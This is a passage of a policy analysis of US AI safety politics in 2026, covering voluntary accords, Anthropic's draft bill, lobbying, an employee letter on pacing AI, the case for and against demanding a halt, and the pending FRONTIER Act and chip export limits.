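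The accord provides for monitoring, an important improvement on the 2023 commitments, which did not. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company could therefore choose a different auditor, ask it a different question and truthfully report that it had complied. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to write shared standards, which might fix this.

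The directors' committee may matter more than it seems, because directors already have legal duties. In 2019, Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker for allegedly having no board-level system to monitor food safety. If a committee received written warnings about a model and ignored them, those warnings would be useful evidence in a similar lawsuit, though the suit would come too late to prevent the harm.

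The government's own voluntary scheme is harder to assess because outsiders aren't allowed to read its framework for reviewing frontier models, so they can't judge whether companies are following it. The framework supports Trump's executive order of 2 June. On 9 September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked him to publish it.

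### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies also make promises about which laws they will support. In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) said that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing a draft bill to members of Congress. The company told Reuters that the draft put its June framework into legislative form, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts summarises the bill in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Large developers would have to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and would have 72 hours to report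 an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

The draft was much more cautious about stopping a model. It also differed from what Amodei asked for six weeks later.

| Question | June framework | October draft | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to state laws? | They survive unless the federal law is very strong | The bill overrides some, including rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | They survive, and states can go further in most areas |
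| Who can stop a model? | Several options, including an agency acting directly or through a court | Only a federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A regulator |
| When? | When a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, or the company skips required evaluations | Only to head off a foreseeable and imminent disaster, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt | When the risk is unacceptable, or safety hasn't kept up with ability |
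| Does automated AI research count as a danger? | Yes, where it could worsen the other listed risks | Not as grounds for stopping a model | Yes, and a waiting period applies |
| Who chooses the evaluators? | Possibly an agency, by random assignment | The company, from evaluators registered with the government | The essay leaves this open |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the bill's threshold, and that AI-powered fraud wouldn't count. Baker Botts notes that no incident the laboratories have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A judge wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, because the threshold applies to future risk, but the department would have to prove that the disaster was imminent, which is difficult when nobody can reliably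 predict what a model will do.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes comments from Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, who found a more serious problem. The Commerce Department would have to show that nothing short of an order would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The bill also appeared to stop states from using their own laws or courts to halt a dangerous model. Calvin concluded that passing it would probably make people less safe than they are under existing law.

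Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, was more favourable at first. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He liked the requirement to employ auditors continuously but criticised the lack of government licensing, without which, he argued, auditors would compete to be the cheapest and least demanding. In July he had applied a similar standard to another bill in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), calling it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

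He also saw an honest reason to limit the power to shut down models, since a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. Anthropic has grounds for that fear, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and the June order kept its most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks. But the bill would also have overridden state rules on outside evaluation, which distrust of the president doesn't explain.

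Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics of the company's draft bill within days. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reviews his reply. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also constrain regulation. He said the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to give states a larger role, and was looking for ways to stop companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators. He added that the draft let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which even Mowshowitz considered a big improvement on earlier rules.

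Cimino's explanation fits a compromise reached at the end of a negotiation. It fits an opening offer less well, because legislators would normally bargain a company's own proposal down.

By 30 November, Bullock had lost patience. He praised Amodei's new essay but said Anthropic had to be judged on its actions, Common Dreams reports. In his view, its past lobbying was consistent with wanting to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. He proposed writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

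The October draft is good evidence that Anthropic's lobbyists asked for less than its chief executive does in public, but Bullock's broader accusation goes further than the record supports. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against the proposed ban on state AI laws, and that this lobbying had angered White House staff. A company that wanted as little oversight as possible would have supported the ban or kept quiet.

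A more recent report is harder to interpret. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, reported in a headline that three senators had been close to proposing an AI safety bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The claim came from unnamed sources through the news outlet Punchbowl. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic thought the bill too strong or too weak, and whether Bullock's accusation holds depends on which it was.

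### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. The money could have gone toward supporting or opposing strong rules. Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups that receive it say which candidates and laws they support.

Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. He has since signed the White House Accord and co-written OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

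Meta put $65 million into its own campaign for the midterms and then withdrew $25 million, Mowshowitz notes in his second post on the draft bill. The remaining $40 million is twice Anthropic's gift.

Companies also lobby through trade groups, which lets them oppose a law without doing so under their own names. In May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The group also promotes an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

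### What makes a commitment hold?

A commitment needs a clear trigger, so that people can agree on whether the company has broken it. The Seoul commitment had a deadline, and most companies published something. Wang and colleagues couldn't determine who had complied with "protect your model weights", which had no clear trigger.

A commitment also needs someone outside the company to check it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Google's late disclosure suggests that journalists can be effective, though they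 found out months after the hacks.

Penalties help, but a fine may be too small to make a company keep its commitments. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that broke one rule for six weeks would risk a fine of up to $42 million, which is less than Meta first put into the midterms. The bill's power to suspend or restrict a developer's work in an emergency is a much stronger threat, because a company can't avoid it by paying.

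Penalties can also make companies promise less, because a company that can be punished for breaking its own published framework has a reason to write a vague one. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it gave a different reason and there is no evidence that the law caused this. A legislature can avoid creating this incentive by setting minimum requirements itself.

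For companies to keep their most expensive promises, their rivals probably also have to be under the same rule. Anthropic's promise to pause stayed in its written policy for more than two years, until the company dropped it because competitors hadn't made the same promise. A federal law with the same trigger for every American developer would remove much of that excuse. The law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so a company could still cite them in opposing it, but once it passed, the company couldn't exempt itself by revising its own policy.

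## Does demanding a pause help or hurt the smaller demands?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it seemed too damaging to the company. To get a company to accept a demand that would hurt it, campaigners have to convince it that refusing would hurt it more.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a one-year halt would cost an AI company $50 billion, while outside audits and a waiting period would cost it $500 million. If the company thinks that accepting them would lower the chance of a halt from 4% to 2%, doing so is worth $1 billion to it. In general, conceding pays when

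fall in the chance of a halt × cost of a halt > cost of the concession

People who demand a moratorium can help the smaller demands by making a halt look more likely. But a developer must also believe that conceding will make a halt less likely. If campaigners will push just as hard whatever it does, and the politicians they influence won't settle for less than a halt either, their pressure gives the developer no reason to concede.

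### Who can make refusal costly?

The November midterms made voters look powerful, but it is easy to read too much into the results. AI and crypto companies spent $250 million, and their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. That total combines two industries, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for its rival Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

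The groups' own behaviour is better evidence. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI groups changing tactics under a bipartisan backlash. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections, which suggests that AI money had become awkward to accept. But much of the anger was about data centres, so it doesn't necessarily show support for any particular safety rule.

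The election gave legislators a tool that doesn't require the president's signature. A committee majority can subpoena executives to testify and hand over documents, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. The industry can also fund campaigns against legislators who oppose it. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary in June. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

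Plaintiffs have asked courts for both a pause and narrower limits. On 12 November, four non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes two narrower requests. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

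The non-profits are suing under California's unfair competition law, and say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, but California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation could qualify by spending its resources to counter the practice it was suing over. A judge is still unlikely to order five companies to halt their work. But if the case survives the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could hurt the companies even if they win.

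OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that developers increasingly want governments and other outsiders to impose restraint on the whole field. Pressure on one developer can therefore turn into support for a law covering all of them.

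Investors and customers can push developers toward more caution or less. Companies must disclose serious risks before selling shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) noted of OpenAI and Anthropic in September, and either a safety failure or a long delay can frighten shareholders. Among customers, the Pentagon applied the most visible pressure in 2026, and it pushed for fewer limits. In February, it fell out with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military use.

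Employees are hard to replace and know what the unreleased models can do. More than 160 people at Google and 40 at OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged the company to refuse classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026).

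Google's staff had won a similar concession in 2018. After thousands of them objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, the company let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. Staff can evidently force a concession, but they may have to win it again a few years later if it isn't written into law.

### The July letter from AI employees

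On 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack became public, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that the world might need to buy time, that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together didn't exist. They asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

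The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A saved copy of the list shows that 267 of the names were anonymous on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatories in total.

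Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes an early breakdown for three companies, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees didn't sign, but the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools.

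The signatories asked for the tools to slow down because they disagreed about whether and when to use them. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that he wasn't in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, wrote that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could support building the tools, but they could hardly have signed the same call for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks the wording is close to the best available trade-off between making a strong statement and getting important people to sign it.

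Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought they had given up too much. He compared the letter to a statement by engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%. Officials would close that bridge immediately, and nobody would begin the statement by saying that the bridge could dramatically improve commutes. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, so readers might support the letter without learning what its signatories feared.

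The letter was weak leverage over the companies. It asked the government to act and required nothing of the employers, and a petition signed by a company's own chief executive hardly threatens the company. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up very little by endorsing it. The letter was more useful as a public admission that slowing down might be necessary, because other people could build on that.

On 3 September, five state lawmakers behind AI safety laws in New York, California and Illinois called on the companies to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which would be jointly negotiated and verifiable by third parties. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but was no replacement for government action, which might be too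 slow. In five weeks, the demand had gone from developing the tools to using them, although a private agreement of this kind could still run into antitrust law.

Nine days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. That sequence fits the theory that small demands help larger ones. But the Hugging Face attack explains the essay at least as well, since a source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in thinking inside the laboratories (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

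### Employees who want training to stop

By late November, some insiders wanted much more than the July letter had asked for. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

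The report doesn't include how many of them wanted training to stop, and Mills doesn't name them. The report shows that the demand for a halt has some support inside the companies, but not that this support comes close to the July letter's. A demand from this group would still be harder to dismiss than one from outside campaigners, because its members have seen the models and the companies need them to build the next ones.

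OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in pretraining a recent model. Neither company agreed to stop training. In Congress, Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz said delaying action until next year was indefensible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

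That morning, Anthropic's shares also fell below the price at which it had first sold them. The report contains no evidence that the employees' warnings caused the fall, and technology investors had other news to worry about that week.

### The case for asking for a halt

Supporters of a large demand argue that it makes smaller ones seem moderate. Mandatory audits, for example, look like a compromise next to a moratorium. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Even if no government agrees, the call could make it easier for a cautious politician to support a waiting period.

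Climate campaigners often give Extinction Rebellion as an example of a large demand helping a smaller one. The group demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and blocked London streets in April 2019. In June, Parliament adopted a target of 2050. But the government had asked its climate advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, about two weeks before the group's public launch, so the protests may have sped up or strengthened a decision already under way.

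Another argument for demanding a pause is that someone who believes only a halt would prevent a catastrophe misleads people by asking for incident reports. If the law comes to require those reports, the public may reasonably conclude that the problem is under control. A simple demand is also easier to remember and rally around than a list of testing requirements.

### The case against asking for a halt

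Others think demanding a pause is bad politics, even if a pause might be good policy. Many people who would support strict rules won't join a campaign to stop AI, and officials may stop inviting campaigners whose main demand they consider impossible. The July letter supports the claim that the demand puts off potential allies, since its organisers got more than a thousand insiders to sign by leaving out the word "pause".

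Opponents of new housing provide a precedent for the indirect approach. They ask for consultations, height limits and environmental reviews, and rarely for a halt to all building. These smaller demands are easier to defend, and together they can stop a great deal of construction. Britain's Town and Country Planning Act of 1947 required permission for nearly all development without banning it. A law requiring AI developers to prove their models safe could work in much the same way.

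The comparison has limits. Housebuilders have less money and influence than AI companies, and governments don't see housebuilding as a race against rival countries. Campaigners against genetically modified crops and nuclear power also got restrictions in many countries while openly opposing the technology itself.

Moderation doesn't always protect a demand from attack, either. Mowshowitz notes that many critics of the July letter ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down now. Some compared its signatories to opponents of data centres or warned of international tyranny. If opponents will describe any rule as a plan to stop AI, asking for less will soften their opposition less than moderates hope, though it may still win over people who haven't made up their minds.

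### What research on radical flanks has found

Researchers call a movement's more extreme wing its radical flank. They have tested whether it helps the moderates by making them look reasonable or hurts them by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

In 2022, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what participants read about a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more. They saw it as less radical by comparison and identified with it more strongly.

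The researchers also tested whether a radical group's extreme agenda produced the effect, as extreme tactics had, and found that it didn't. This result is more relevant to AI because most campaigning for a moratorium, which is an extreme agenda in this sense, uses ordinary methods such as lawsuits and advertising. The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that simply demanding a moratorium makes audits more popular.

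They are also a poor argument for adopting extreme tactics. In six earlier experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and a colleague found that people gave less support to movements that used more extreme forms of protest. A radical group might help moderate groups but lose support itself, which is a bad result if nothing less than the radicals' demand would be enough.

In a 2024 study, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

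A rise of 2.6 percentage points is about 37 people in a sample of that size. The study had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, and the United Nations climate conference in Egypt began the day before the protests. Awareness and support were linked within the same people, which makes the protests a more plausible cause but doesn't rule out the conference. People can also like Friends of the Earth more without wanting a particular law.

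Neither study found the damage to moderates that critics of a moratorium fear. But neither was about AI, and both measured public attitudes. A senator deciding whether to meet a campaigner, or a company deciding whether to accept an audit, may react differently from the public.

Research on bargaining gives somewhat better support for starting with a large demand. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. None agreed. When the researchers then asked them to chaperone a group of young offenders on one trip to the zoo, half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request.

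In a follow-up, a different person made the second request, and only about one in ten agreed. The large request seems to have worked because the person asking appeared to make a concession, so the student felt pressure to make one too. These were small groups of students deciding whether to do a favour, so the result may not carry over to a company with billions of dollars at stake and lawyers to advise it.

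It does suggest that a politician who proposes a ban and then offers something narrower could gain more than two separate groups would by asking for different things. Casar has begun to do something like this by talking of a "skinny bill". He can also agree to a compromise, which an outside campaign group usually can't.

### Does a partial win end the pressure for more?

Under the bargaining rule above, a company makes a concession because it expects that to lower the chance of a halt. People who want a moratorium should worry about this, because the concession may be worth having but it also reduces the pressure on the company to stop.

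The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed a failed attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a full ban after the test moratorium of 1958–1961 collapsed, but they couldn't agree on inspections to check for underground explosions. By early 1963, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. So they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which other countries could detect from outside, and allowed underground tests to continue.

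The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, a major reason the public had turned against testing, but it did little to stop the arms race. More than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests ever conducted came after it was signed, nearly all of them underground. President Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and well-funded weapons laboratories to win the support of American military leaders.

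Public concern faded quickly. The historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by the mid-1960s. The treaty contributed to this decline by curbing the radioactive fallout that parents knew was getting into their children's milk, but tension had also eased after the Cuban missile crisis, and the peace movement soon turned to the Vietnam War.

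The treaty's preamble committed the three governments to keep negotiating for an end to all tests. They and other countries didn't finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force. Stating a long-term goal is not enough to sustain pressure for it.

AI companies could end up with their own version of underground nuclear testing. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling access only through products for particular fields. The public would then see fewer alarming releases while developers kept building. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A law aimed only at released models could also reduce public alarm while development continued.

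The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which Irreplaceable has taken as its model, made a large demand and drew wide public support. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied in New York. That November, voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it.

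Congress was much less helpful. In May 1983 the House weakened a freeze resolution with amendments, then passed it by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, with votes from some of the freeze's supporters. Backing a popular but non-binding resolution had let members please the campaigners without giving up a weapon. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states the following year.

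The freeze never happened, but the campaign may have helped bring about smaller agreements. Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in early 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Some historians give the peace movement considerable credit, while others mainly credit Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The campaign didn't prevent a deal, which counts against the view that an ambitious demand ruins the chances of a modest one.

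The partial test ban treaty of 1963 didn't make a bigger victory impossible either. Former freeze campaigners kept working for an end to testing, and in 1992 Congress voted for a temporary halt. The United States carried out its last nuclear test that September. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and 29 years had passed since the treaty. Campaigners who expect AI to automate its own research within a few years can't wait that long for a second chance.

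## Which demands could become law now?

New limits on selling AI chips to China could become law within weeks. Federal bills requiring developers to report incidents and admit auditors could plausibly become law in the next Congress, though probably only if President Trump agrees to sign them. A moratorium has almost no chance before the next president takes office in January 2029, unless a disaster changes many minds. State and European laws already require some of what campaigners want from the federal government.

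### The votes in the next Congress

The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The 56 includes independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders.

A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Congress can override a presidential veto with two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber.

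| Goal | House votes needed | House Republicans needed | Senate votes needed | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill that Trump will sign | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Pass a bill over his veto | 290 | 31 | 67 | 11 |

These numbers hold if everyone votes and no Democrat defects. Trump's signature lowers the number of votes a bill needs by 72 in the House and seven in the Senate.

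Democrats could try to get around the 60-vote rule in two ways. They could use the special procedure for budget bills, but Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, which would almost certainly rule out a limit on training runs. They could also change the 60-vote rule by a simple majority. The president could still veto a bill passed either way.

A recent law shows how hard it would be to override a veto. In November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects by 63 votes to 32, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). With 95 senators voting, an override would have taken 64 votes, so even this broadly supported bill would have fallen one short. It didn't need an override because Trump wanted it. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that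 he signed it on 3 December and praised its Democratic sponsors by name. The law also requires new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply.

Congress can override a Trump veto when a bill matters enough to both parties. It did so once in his first term, in January 2021, after he vetoed the annual defence bill. Legislators try to attach other measures to that bill because it passes every year.

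Bills that don't pass by 3 January expire with the old Congress. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills have to start again in committee.

### Trump and the party leaders

In September, Trump said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He prefers arrangements his administration controls. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

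The administration is also trying to make the voluntary White House Accord look effective. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for compliance checks. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January. Trump can argue that a law is unnecessary if the companies meet these dates, but missing them would give supporters of a law a good new argument.

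Some of Trump's officials have gone further than he has. Bullock notes that senior officials considered requiring licences before release, as the government does for new drugs, and that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. This suggests that Trump may object less to stopping a model than to a law specifying when he must stop one.

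He has also opposed fairly mild laws. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would mainly have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

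Democratic leaders want AI legislation but haven't agreed on what it should contain or which committee should write it. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special AI panel, though some incoming committee leaders oppose one. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hasn't said where he stands on a joint committee. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, has a bill that would let the government shut down AI systems.

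The Associated Press reports that Republican leaders in Congress have mostly promoted innovation over safeguards. Individual Republicans have still sponsored safety bills. Jay Obernolte of California co-wrote the main House bill. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has a bill that would make developers and operators liable when their agents hack into computers. A safety bill needs only four Republican senators to reach Trump's desk, which looks achievable, but winning eleven would be much harder.

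### Chip limits in the defence bill

Congress is closest to acting on chip exports. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the only legislator whose approval negotiators still needed to put three measures into this year's defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and Trump has to sign it.

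- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies selling chips of the Blackwell generation or better to China. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

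Negotiators weakened the Match Act slightly. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current one would let them do so with American permission. It is unclear how long the Blackwell ban would last. Lau and colleagues described an updated text with a permanent ban, but Eastland reports a minimum of 18 months.

These measures have unusually wide support. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a House committee advanced an earlier version of the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. They could try again, but Trump has often said that China shouldn't have Blackwell chips.

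These limits would help people who want a pause. They could give the United States more time to slow down safely by holding back Chinese developers, and tracking exported chips would provide part of the record that treaty inspectors would need. But the tracking wouldn't cover chips inside the United States, where most frontier training takes place, and none of the three measures requires an American developer to test or delay a model.

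### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Under its proposed trade, Democrats would get federal oversight of frontier developers, and Republicans would get a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

The draft would have required developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular audits by licensed private organisations. The federal AI testing centre would have become a regulator with the power to make rules and an authorised budget of $100 million a year. Bullock thought this rule-making power was the draft's main advantage over state laws. He gave the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only superficially,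 whereas a federal regulator could set a minimum quality for such frameworks.

But the draft had no clear rule for what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The government could punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and gave the government power to stop a model, but provided no money for the new regulator. Employees could report a danger to the government through a confidential channel, but the bill left out the draft's whistleblower protections, so it wouldn't protect them from being sacked for reporting.

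The bill would require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about it and report incidents. Larger developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.

The House sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, and it has not had a floor vote. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting it. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

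### Could the bill stop a dangerous model?

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". An initial order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the secretary could renew an order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. A company that defied a final order for all 90 days would risk $900 million for a single violation, which is enough to matter even to a frontier developer.

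The FRONTIER Act's weakness is its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Critics attacked essentially the same threshold in Anthropic's October draft. Unlike that draft, the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act without first asking a judge.

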